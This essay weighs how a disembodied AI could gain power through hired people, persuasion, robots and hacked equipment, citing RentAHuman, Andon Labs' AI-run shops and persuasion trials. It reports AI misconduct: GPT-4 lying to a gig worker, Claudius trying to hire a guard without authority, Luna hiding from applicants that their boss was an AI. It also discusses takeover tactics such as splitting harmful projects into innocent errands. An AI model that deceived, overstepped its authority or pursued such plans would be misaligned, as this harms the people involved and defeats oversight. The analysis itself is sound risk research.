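Amodei's limits on what intelligence can speed up also apply inside a laboratory, where they can be calculated. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. He asks how fast a research team with a fixed budget would progress if its machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do.

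The benefit of extra intelligence depends on a number θ, which measures how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Jones suggests −1 as a typical value, because a study that estimated θ for hundreds of fields found a median of about −1. At that value, tasks combine like the legs of a relay race, in which one very fast runner can't make up for three slow ones.

Suppose a team spends a third of its budget on machines. If the machines become infinitely good, the team makes progress only 2.25 times as fast. The machines' third of the work now takes no time, which makes the project 1.5 times as fast. The money that used to go on machines can now pay for 50% more people, which makes it another 1.5 times as fast, and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If AI improves only half of the machine tasks, because the others need things like microscopes and particle accelerators, the team makes progress only 1.44 times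 as fast.

The share of human tasks that AI can take over matters far more than how capable it is at them. In the same model, infinitely capable AI makes progress 4 times as fast if it takes over a quarter of the tasks, and 225 times as fast if it takes over 90%. A tenfold increase requires AI to take over about half, however capable it is. In Jones' terms, a data centre full of geniuses won't transform a field where most of the work can't be done on a computer.

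Jones's model helps explain why AI has sped up mathematics so much more than the laboratory sciences. He also gives a reason to expect bottlenecks in his own field, economics. His computer takes a minute to do a calculation for a large regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved at anything like that rate.

This example shows only that faster calculation wasn't enough. A better mind might choose different tasks instead of doing the same ones faster, just as the plan for the salty bottles replaced hundreds of tests with ten. Jones keeps the set of tasks fixed, so he can't count this gain. His estimate of θ also comes from differences between human researchers, and nobody knows whether it would hold for much more capable AI. His figures are for the initial increase in speed, and later gains would be smaller in fields where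 discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out.

Jones considers even modest gains important. Over 150 years, productivity growth of 1.8% a year raises living standards about fifteenfold, while growth of 2.6% raises them about fiftyfold. A small increase in the rate of research could therefore change the world a great deal, though slowly enough for people to adapt.

### Total output and one agent's share

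Kording and Marinescu, Jones and the growth estimate all deal with how much an economy or a research team produces in total. The third premise is about power, which also depends on how much of the result an agent controls. Intelligence can increase an agent's share without increasing the total. Each game in a chess tournament gives the players one point between them, however well they play. In a model of total output, skill at chess would therefore be worth nothing, but the more skilful player takes most of the points. Similarly, if two companies bid for the same mine, the one with better forecasts may get it at a bargain price without increasing the mine's output.

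Low returns to intelligence for society as a whole therefore don't rule out high returns for one agent in competition with others. Society can also gain much more than the individual does, as when Trevithick added a great deal to output and died poor. And if all competitors in a market have similar AI systems, none of them gains an advantage, as with the poker players who all learned from the same websites.

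An agent that does keep its gains can overtake others by growing faster than they do, but this may take a very long time if it starts with little. Suppose a newcomer has a billionth of everyone else's combined wealth. If its wealth grows by 7% a year and theirs by 5%, it will need about 1,100 years to catch up. If it can double its wealth every year, it will need about 32 years. Both figures assume that the others keep growing at 5% and do nothing to stop it, which becomes less plausible as the newcomer grows.

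## Acting through other people: payment and persuasion

A newcomer with hardly any wealth doesn't have to build everything it needs, because people already have hands, cars and workshops. If some of them agree to help, the newcomer can act through them. This is the easiest way for the second premise to be true, and Yudkowsky and Soares support it with their example of crime bosses in prison.

### Running a gang from prison

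A gang boss in prison can't communicate much better than Bauby could. He can send word through visitors or a smuggled phone, but he can't go and check whether anyone has obeyed. People outside still collect money and punish rivals for him, which is good evidence that someone can direct a large organisation with limited communication.

But most of these bosses built their organisations before they went to prison. The people who receive their orders know who sent them and have seen what happens to anyone who disobeys. Some owe the boss their position, and others are his relatives. They wouldn't carry out the same orders from a stranger.

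The political scientist David Skarbek has explained how the Mexican Mafia, a prison gang, takes a share of the earnings of drug dealers on the streets of southern California, including dealers who don't belong to it. They pay because they expect to go to prison sooner or later, and the gang can hurt them there. Its power outside prison therefore depends on having members inside who can use violence. An AI system with no body and no allies could make the same threat but couldn't carry it out. It could try blackmail instead, but it would first need to discover a secret.

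Some gangs did start in prison, such as Brazil's First Capital Command, which eight prisoners founded in 1993. By 2006, its imprisoned leaders could set off revolts in dozens of prisons and attacks across São Paulo. But the founders could fight, they lived among thousands of men with the same grievances, and the gang took more than ten years to become that powerful.

The closest human parallel to a mind with only a text connection is probably Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown person or group who invented Bitcoin. In October 2008, Nakamoto posted a design for a digital currency to a mailing list, under a name nobody there had heard of. Strangers ran the software, fixed its faults and eventually filled warehouses with machines to support it. Nakamoto paid them no wages, and they joined because the idea interested them and, later, because it could make them rich.

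Nakamoto's case is strong evidence that words and code can recruit helpers without a reputation, a public identity or threats. But many other people have posted clever designs that nobody took up. Nakamoto also had little control over the helpers, who did what suited them and carried on without their founder after 2011.

### A marketplace where agents hire people

Paying someone takes less trust than asking for a favour, because the worker only has to believe that the money will come. In February 2026, two software developers launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for jobs that need a body. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, describes how it works. An agent searches profiles by location, skill and price, or posts a task and waits for applications. The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof, usually a photograph.

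People signed up very quickly. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reports that in the site's early days more than 160,000 people had offered their services, while only 81 agents were posting jobs. By March, according to Becher, the site had over 590,000 people, and one of the founders put the number of completed jobs at about 5,500, fewer than one for every hundred people. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the site's own July count as 776,000 sign-ups. In early December, the home page, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles but gave no number for agents or completed tasks.

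These figures support one claim by Yudkowsky and Soares, that a very large number of people are willing to take orders from software. But signing up is free, so the count doesn't measure how many would turn up and do the work.

The reporter Reece Rogers tried the work and described it in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), which The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises. At first no agent contacted him, though he asked for only $5 an hour. One then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each, but the meeting place changed while he was in a taxi, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. Every job he found was advertising for an AI start-up. Becher adds that, in Rogers's experience,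 human founders were closely managing some of the supposedly independent agents.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February. About a third (32.7%) had come through the connections meant for software, and the rest through the ordinary web page. People can use the software connections too, so that third is not a count of AI employers. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than 90% of the tasks could be done remotely, even though the site sells physical presence.

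Requesters had marked 37 of the tasks as completed, but 35 of those had no record of anyone filling the job. The 303 tasks offered 12,049 places for workers. Mehta and Deshkumar give two counts of the places filled, both below 3%. One of the researchers did a small task as a test, following an Instagram page, and never received a reply or any money. Simple filters flagged 52 of the tasks for signs of fraud or other abuse, and only one was a false alarm.

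A few tasks closely resemble what the second premise describes. An account called "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining "I need a body", and got 31 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar think an AI agent probably wrote the offer, though they can't be sure. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes another agent's request for someone to hand a cold Pepsi to a man called David, introduced as "My human", at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30.

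David presumably paid for the Pepsi. Krook notes that an agent can hire people on such sites only after a user gives it a credit card or a login. It can then use other people's hands, cars and senses, for example by asking a courier whether some food smells bad. A mind without resources would first have to get money and an account. A lawyer writing in JURIST signed up from Iran and was told that paid tasks were not available in his country. Payment systems exclude many people, and may be even harder for an AI acting without an owner to use.

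Getting money may be the easier part. Agents can already do a fair share of remote freelance work, and at least one AI system has got money by asking. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that had been asking for funds on social media. Later that year, a stranger created a cryptocurrency inspired by its posts, and the chatbot's holdings were soon worth over $1 million. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, reviewed its posts and looked after the money, so the chatbot never had to open an account or keep one open.

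### Agents as managers

Running a business is a harder test than hiring someone for an errand, because the manager has to keep both workers and customers. The start-up Andon Labs has given AI agents several businesses to run. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one of the first, a small shop in Anthropic's offices that an agent called Claudius managed. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

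In the second phase, Claudius had newer models, better records of what it had paid for its stock, and a procedure that made it check prices and delivery times before answering customers. It rarely had a week with a loss. But it was still easy to fool. A member of staff convinced it, without evidence, that a vote had made his colleague Mihir the head of the business. It also tried to hire a security guard, which it had no authority to do, and offered $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. People still approved its purchases, delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* got one of these vending agents to give away its entire stock. By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was more confident, and told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much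 better.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in an account and gave Luna a debit card. Luna also had a phone number, an email address and a view through the security cameras, according to blooloop. It chose the goods, prices and decor, advertised for staff, interviewed them by phone and hired them. SFist (2026) reports that Luna didn't tell applicants at the start that their only boss would be an AI. Luna also failed to schedule anyone for opening day, but got an employee to come in at the last minute.

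Luna's success shows that an agent with only a phone and a computer can find people who will open a shop every morning. However, the employees' contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and legal protection. They had to trust a company that they could take to court, so we can't conclude that people would work for an AI with no person or company backing it.

The business itself has done badly. After about five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Sales had brought in about $20,000, roughly half the rent for that period, and running the AI had cost about the same amount. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

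Luna was also a very lenient boss. Entrepreneur reports that it approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. It wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it and let one employee arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Andon Labs later asked Luna to look up its policies and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

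The leniency may come from training rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, and Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models had made larger profits in tests. An agent with other aims might negotiate harder, but its staff might also leave sooner.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, has had similar trouble. In its first weeks it took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, according to Futurism. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first orders, which included 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

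Andon Labs later moved Mona to newer models from OpenAI, and Mona then made the opposite mistake. Because some pastries had gone to waste in the summer, it stopped ordering pastries and fresh food. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* reports that groups of customers now come in at lunchtime, find almost nothing to eat and leave. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

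No human manager ran a similar shop for comparison, and many new shops and cafés fail, so we can't say exactly how much worse the agents are. But Luna and Mona started with the money, premises, staff and legal cover that a disembodied mind is supposed to lack, and they still failed, mostly through bad judgment. This fits the view that thinking matters a great deal, and it makes current agents a poor guide to how well a better mind would do.

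The help they received better shows what a mind without such help would face. In Sweden, signing a contract or dealing with the authorities usually requires BankID, an app tied to a citizen's identity number. The Israeli news site ynet explains that Mona could not get its own BankID. One barista said Mona would have had great difficulty managing if he had not been there in person to fix problems.

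Agents have also brought people together for events. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions a storytelling evening that language models planned and invited people to. Twenty-three people came to it, in a San Francisco park in June 2025. The agents had email accounts, an existing online audience and a human volunteer to host. The supplement also mentions that hundreds of people turned up in Dublin in 2024 for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, after the people running a website published a partly AI-written listing. Both cases show that text can easily draw a crowd when people only have to give up an evening.

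### Changing people's minds

A mind without money would have to rely on persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest trial of conversational AI so far in *Science* in December 2025. It involved 76,977 people in Britain, who talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by about 26.

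Much of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wore off within a month, but 36% to 42% of it remained when the researchers contacted people again. That is a lot for one short conversation, and an AI system that people use every day could repeat the message.

Further training for persuasion increased models' persuasive effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Size mattered much less, since a model trained with ten times as much computing power was only about 1.6 points more persuasive. The most effective method was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and in the most persuasive set-up about 30% of the claims were wrong.

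Attitudes to politicians are harder to change. In another trial, published in *Nature* the same month, about 2,300 Americans talked to a model before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were around 10 points.

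In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 1,242 people take a quiz while either a language model or another person tried to steer them towards particular answers. The human persuaders could earn a bonus by succeeding. Participants followed the model's advice about 8 percentage points more often than the human's. This advantage is far smaller than a chess engine's over a human player.

People who change their answer on an opinion scale may not act differently. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported two experiments with nearly 15,000 people that also measured actions, such as signing a real petition or giving money to charity. Talking to a model raised the share of people who signed by about 20 percentage points. The researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most. So a model could be better or worse at getting people to act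 than the opinion trials suggest.

All these trials share features that favour the persuader. The researchers paid people to take part, nobody argued for the other side, and the participants had little to lose by agreeing to, for example, give a signature, which takes a few seconds. No trial has asked people to risk their job or their freedom for a chatbot, for ethical reasons, so we have little experimental evidence about the kind of help that would matter most in a struggle for power.

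### Whether people are easy to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us assume. He reasons that communication could not have evolved if it had regularly harmed listeners, because they would have stopped listening. People therefore compare what they hear with what they already believe, judge the arguments and keep track of who has been reliable. They more often err by rejecting something true than by accepting something false.

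One of his examples is Nazi propaganda on the radio, which increased hostility to Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism but seems to have reduced it elsewhere. Another is the 2016 rumour that powerful people were holding children captive in a Washington pizzeria. Many people told pollsters they believed it, but hardly any behaved as if they did. Some left the restaurant a one-star review, and one man arrived with a rifle to free the children. Mercier concludes that most people hold such beliefs without acting on them.

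The persuasion trials partly fit this. If people respond to evidence and arguments, a model that supplies dozens of relevant factual claims should shift their views, and it did. But many of those claims were wrong, and the participants had no easy way to check them. Mercier's mechanisms work best on subjects people know something about, and a very knowledgeable mind could choose to argue about other subjects. An AI system can also build a record of reliability by answering a person's questions correctly for years.

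Users' attachment to GPT-4o seems to count against Mercier's view. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it released a successor, but so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the supplement to their book, GPT-4o was flattering people just out of habit. They ask what a smart AI could do if it were trying to raise an army of supporters.

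Flattery is a special case, though, because people are probably least on guard against being told what they would like to believe. Krook describes a much darker example from 2021, when a mentally ill man, Jaswant Singh Chail, told his chatbot companion that he meant to kill the Queen, and it replied that this was "very wise". Police arrested him in the castle grounds with a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. But he had brought the plan to the conversation himself. It must be much harder to talk someone into a project he doesn't want to take part in.

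OpenAI had also given GPT-4o its audience of hundreds of millions of people, who had used it for more than a year. When the company withdrew it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, its supporters protested again, without success. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That could mean hundreds of thousands of people, but they had no access to the computers it ran on and could put pressure on the company only by complaining and cancelling their subscriptions.

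A persuader may need to convince only one person, if that person has the right access. In a few informal role-playing games, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and sometimes got another player to agree to release him. This suggests that a determined talker can win a single concession from someone who intends to refuse.

### From one errand to lasting cooperation

A lie told to get a short task done only has to be believed for a few minutes. In a test OpenAI reported in 2023, a gig worker asked GPT-4, half joking, whether it was a robot. It said it had poor eyesight, and the worker did the job. To keep the same worker for a year, GPT-4 would have had to remember the lie, explain why it could never meet in person, and avoid raising suspicion in anyone the worker talked to.

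*AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a 2023 essay by Adam Elkus in The New Atlantis, argues that people would frustrate an AI's plans. Elkus uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for everything that goes wrong when a plan is carried out, and he thinks other people are its greatest source. His main example is Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it with a small circle and relied on reports from spies and officers, who each had a reason to tell their superiors what they wanted to hear. Elkus also mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to raise the fares set by the companies' software. He expects swindlers to manipulate a scheming AI in the same way.

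Claudius's customers did that. But friction affects human leaders too, and some of them still gain enormous power. Putin badly misjudged Ukraine, yet a large army still invaded when he ordered it to. An AI system might be misled less by false reports than he was, since it could question thousands of people separately and compare their answers. Elkus says his objections don't decisively refute the scenarios he criticises.

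Opposition matters more than unreliability, because an agent can make up for unreliable helpers by paying for more of them, as long as nobody minds what it is doing. Suppose a project takes twenty jobs in a row, and each worker does the job properly nine times out of ten. The project then succeeds only 12% of the time. If the agent hires three people for each job and only one of them has to get it right, the project succeeds 98% of the time.

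Now suppose somebody would stop the project if they heard about it, and each worker has a 1% chance of telling them. With twenty workers, there is an 18% chance that at least one talks. With sixty, the chance is 45%, so the extra workers who made the project more reliable also made it much harder to hide. The numbers are invented, and real workers' decisions aren't independent, but adding workers for reliability does make secrecy harder.

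An agent could try to avoid this by telling people as little as possible. JURIST warns that software could divide a harmful project into small errands that each look innocent, so that no worker would have anything to report. But workers who don't know the purpose of a job can't correct the plan. The baristas in Stockholm knew they were working in a café, so they could tell Mona that the eggs would explode. A warehouse worker who didn't know what the eggs were for would have put them on the shelf. Banks and hiring sites also see many errands at once, and may notice a pattern that no single worker could.

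Prison bosses solve the problem with fear and loyalty, which take years to build. Governments and companies solve it mostly with pay, habit and legal authority. A newcomer with none of these could still offer people something they want, as Nakamoto did, but it would then have to keep its helpers' interests in line with its own.

Secrecy is also unnecessary if the people who could stop the project approve of it. Andon Labs wanted Luna to have staff, money and premises, so Luna didn't have to deceive or outwit anyone to get them. The company also helped when Luna had trouble with permits.

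## Acting through machines: robots, connected equipment and self-sufficiency

Luna and Mona could order stock and hire staff, but they depended on people to unlock the door and carry the boxes. An AI system that could do such work through machines wouldn't have to pay or persuade anyone to do it. This is another way the second premise could be true. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this realistic because they think robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies.

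### The number of robots

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). Factories have one robot for every 66 workers worldwide and one for every nine in South Korea. Most industrial robots are arms that stand in one place and repeat a few movements. Manufacturers also shipped almost 250,000 service robots for professional use, nearly half of them for moving goods.

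Humanoid robots, which companies build to do many different jobs in places designed for people, are far less common. The federation counted 7,000 sales worldwide for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many of the buyers were research institutions, or companies that wanted data for training AI models. Carmakers were trying them out in single or double figures.

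Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 conflict. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* gives one research firm's figure of about 19,100 worldwide. Another firm, Counterpoint, counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). But Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite an industry report that China alone shipped more than 40,000. The gap may come from different definitions of a humanoid. Both research firms found that shipments had nearly quadrupled from a year earlier.

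Prices are falling too. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the average humanoid from Unitree, a large Chinese maker, cost about $23,000 in 2025, 72% less than in 2023. It also cites Counterpoint's finding that more than 60% of the robots shipped in early 2026 went into entertainment, data collection or research. A mind that took control of every humanoid on Earth would get about a hundred thousand bodies, roughly the workforce of one large company, and most of them would never have done useful work.

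### From car parts to rubbish bins

The best results come from factories. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which the Gemini Robotics 2.5 model controlled a humanoid robot, Apollo 2, on live production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and laid them on trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

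A 96% success rate is less useful than it sounds if nobody is there to deal with the failures. If attempts are independent, twenty in a row will all succeed only 44% of the time. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that a DeepMind director expects the remaining 4% to be difficult. DeepMind's head of robotics added that developers have to choose between accuracy at particular tasks and the ability to do many.

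Homes are harder for robots to work in than factories. The American company Figure tested its robots in 30 homes that they had not trained in, on chores such as folding towels and making beds. They completed 56% of the trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. An older Figure robot did much better at a single job in a BMW plant, where it moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour.

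A test in a Shanghai convenience store had more varied results. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, describes six humanoids that worked a 24-hour shift and handled 1,730 tasks. Four finished, one could not stock the shelves, and another couldn't get round a full rubbish bin, which a person would have moved, and walked out of the shop. Neely is a business consultant retelling a newsletter's report, so the details are second-hand, but the failures are of a familiar kind.

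### Whether software or hands hold robots back

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who expects AI to become able to overpower humanity, argues that humanoid robots have worse brains than bodies (*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee). If she is right, a more capable AI could get much more out of the robots that already exist.

Figure's trials are good evidence for her view. The company also tested a version of its model that had not learned from a large collection of recorded human behaviour, keeping the other training conditions the same. That version completed 9% of the trials, against 56% for the full model. Software also transfers between bodies. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that one of Google's models can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours,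 typically from fewer than 200 examples. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for robots, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that the three great successes of machine learning (turning speech into text, labelling images and producing language) took more than enough raw data. In each case, engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered. They could do this because people had long been recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing. Telephone engineers, for example, had to know which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, transmit it and play it back.

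A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and the muscles also sense force. Several companies train humanoids mainly on videos of people using their hands, but the videos don't record touch or force. Brooks thinks such training can't produce real dexterity, however many videos there are. He expected the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has since predicted that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

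His most vivid evidence is two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after researchers have numbed her fingertips, she fumbles, fails to pick up a match from the table, and needs about four times as long.

The videos show how much we rely on touch, as Brooks says. But the woman in them still lit the match, though slowly and clumsily, with a human brain and poor touch. This suggests that a very good mind could do a fair amount with today's robot hands. The experiment overstates how well a robot would do, though, because she could still feel with the rest of her hand, sense the force in her muscles, and draw on a lifetime of practice with fingers that worked.

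Robots' results fit both views. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates for the model Google released in July 2026. With the same five-fingered hands, a robot unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. The hand can evidently grip and turn a bulb, but getting the thread to catch is harder. A person does that largely by feel, though a better controller might do it by sight. The robot sealed a ziplock bag 40% of the time and tied a rubbish bag 44% of the time. Success rates with simple two-fingered grippers were mostly higher, such as 74% for picking things up and putting them down.

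Gemini Robotics 2.5 came out less than four months later, with success rates 30% to 100% higher, depending on the task. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes the model's dexterity as human-level, which was still a goal in July. Doubling the July success rate for the ziplock bag would give 80%, well below what most adults manage. But such fast progress with existing hands is hard to reconcile with the view that robots can't improve much until engineers solve touch. Robots may also be able to make up for poor touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for poorer eyesight. Lee suggests that if robots were cheap and reliable but had bad hands, we could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

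Software can do much less about wear. A wire that bends often enough will break, and Hindustan Times reports that the American company Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. An elbow that bent every two seconds would reach that number in about 15 months of continuous work. A clever controller might move the robot more gently, but the wire couldn't heal itself as a cut finger does. The evidence so far favours Cotra on what robots can do in an afternoon, but her critics have a stronger case about how well robots can keep working for years.

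### Equipment that takes orders from computers

A mind can affect the physical world without humanoid robots, because computers already control pumps, cranes, trains, warehouse lifts and the switches of power grids. Anyone who can send such a machine valid instructions can make it move, even from another continent. In December 2015, hackers remotely broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies and cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers.

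*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, considers how far this could go. It calls robots "cyber-physical systems" because each has digital parts that an attacker could take over and physical parts that the attacker could then control. Robots of the same model may share a flaw, so an attack that works on one could work on all of them. If millions of capable robots were in use, a single software update might put them under the control of an enemy, which could be a hostile state or an AI system acting on its own.

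The damage a hacked robot can do depends on what its owner bought it for. Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner is far less dangerous than a hacked humanoid. They worry most about robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and run an advanced AI model onboard. Such a robot would be hard to stop by cutting its connection. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on remote servers, so the robots it controls would lose their controller if the network went down, but Google's July release also included a smaller model that runs on the robot itself.

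Vermeer and colleagues suggest giving each robot only the strength, reach and computing power its job requires. Other options are to allow software updates only through a cable at an authorised station, and to block all wireless signals except those from approved controllers. They admit that what makes a robot dangerous also makes it useful, so nearly every restriction has an economic cost. Governments have begun to act on part of the problem. An ninh Thủ đô reports that in July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots, citing national security and cybersecurity.

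The analysis describes what could happen in a future with far more robots and better AI, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Later evidence supports its assumption about AI systems' hacking skills. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though the models had their safeguards off and some extra starting access, and faced no active defenders.

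Real networks often have defenders, who would have good reason to respond if machines began to misbehave. Persuading a robot to do something dangerous is also getting harder. Google's newest robot system resisted about 99% of disguised requests for unsafe actions in the company's tests. Those tests don't cover an attacker who bypasses the model and takes over the underlying computer.

An intruder with access to a machine is also limited to what that machine can do. Someone who controlled all 5 million industrial robots could make them weld, lift and paint whatever was in front of them. To make them build something new, somebody would have to bring different parts, fit different tools and bolt many of the arms down somewhere else.

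### Causing harm, keeping influence and doing without people

An AI system would need very different means to cause harm, to gain lasting influence, and to do without humans altogether, but arguments about AI and machines often don't distinguish between these.

Harm requires the least, because a system needs access to something dangerous or important only until the damage is done. The hackers who cut power in Ukraine had no robots and no public support. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. An AI system that caused a disaster wouldn't have to survive it. But the power to destroy is narrow. Someone who can black out a city can't use the same switches to get a factory built there, unless people give in to the threat of another blackout.

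To keep its influence, a system needs people or machines that keep carrying out its decisions, and it needs the people who could stop it to cooperate, not notice, or be unable to act. It doesn't need robots. Suppose a power company lets an AI system run its grid because the system does it better than the staff could. The system would have a great deal of lasting influence even though people still climbed the pylons and replaced the transformers. Human rulers also depend on other people's work, since none of them could grow the food for an army alone. An AI system can also hire workers, as long as it has money to pay them and the law lets them work for it.

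Doing without people is much harder. A system would need machines for every physical job its survival depends on, including repairing those machines and making new ones. Cotra thinks AI systems would probably have to reach this point before they could drive humanity extinct. That is true of a system that has to keep running afterwards to achieve its goals, but not of one that doesn't care about its own survival or wrongly believes it can manage alone.

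We can learn little about one of these achievements from evidence about another. A successful attack on a computer network isn't evidence that AI could run a copper mine. AI systems that couldn't keep running for a month without human technicians might still have enormous influence over those technicians' lives.

### How soon AI could maintain itself

Cotra calls AI systems self-sufficient if they could survive and keep growing in number after a plague killed every human. They would have to keep their power stations running, repair whatever broke, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make more chips. She thinks AI systems will more likely than not be self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of this within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

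Lee and Cotra disagree partly about how quickly enough robots could be built. Lee thinks replacing people would take 100 million to a billion robots, and that building them would take 10 to 20 years from the first fully capable prototype. Cotra asks whether, if production doubles every year, we should extrapolate that growth as we might for solar panels. Counterpoint expects shipments of just over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If that number doubled every year, factories would have made about 102 million by the end of 2036, which just reaches Lee's lower figure within Cotra's ten years. Bank of America's forecast, reported by The Straits Times, of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030 implies growth nearly that fast.

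Lee agrees that production becomes predictable once it takes off, and says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would move him towards Cotra's view. The figures for 2026 should therefore move him somewhat. But he doesn't think future growth should be projected from the present robots, because their hands are too crude and they break too easily. Experience has also made him wary of extrapolation. Six years before the debate, he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear on pavements everywhere. They worked well, and the company that made them has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere. Self-driving cars handled 99% of situations a decade ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take them to handle 99.99%.

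Repair matters as much as production. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. If another robot can fix it in a day, the fleet spends about a seventh of its working time on repairs. If each repair takes a robot more than a week, the fleet can't keep itself going, and building more robots doesn't help because each one adds more repair work than it can do. The robots would also need spare motors, and the factories that make the motors would need repairs too.

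Another difficulty is that the jobs left for people are scattered. People have to climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under floors to connect them. If chip-making needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, and robots can do 99% of the work there, someone still has to be at the mine to do the rest. Lee expects companies to keep pairing cheap, specialised machines with people who do the remaining awkward tasks, because this costs less than a humanoid that does everything. The estimate of how fast a fully automated economy could grow does not account for this problem.

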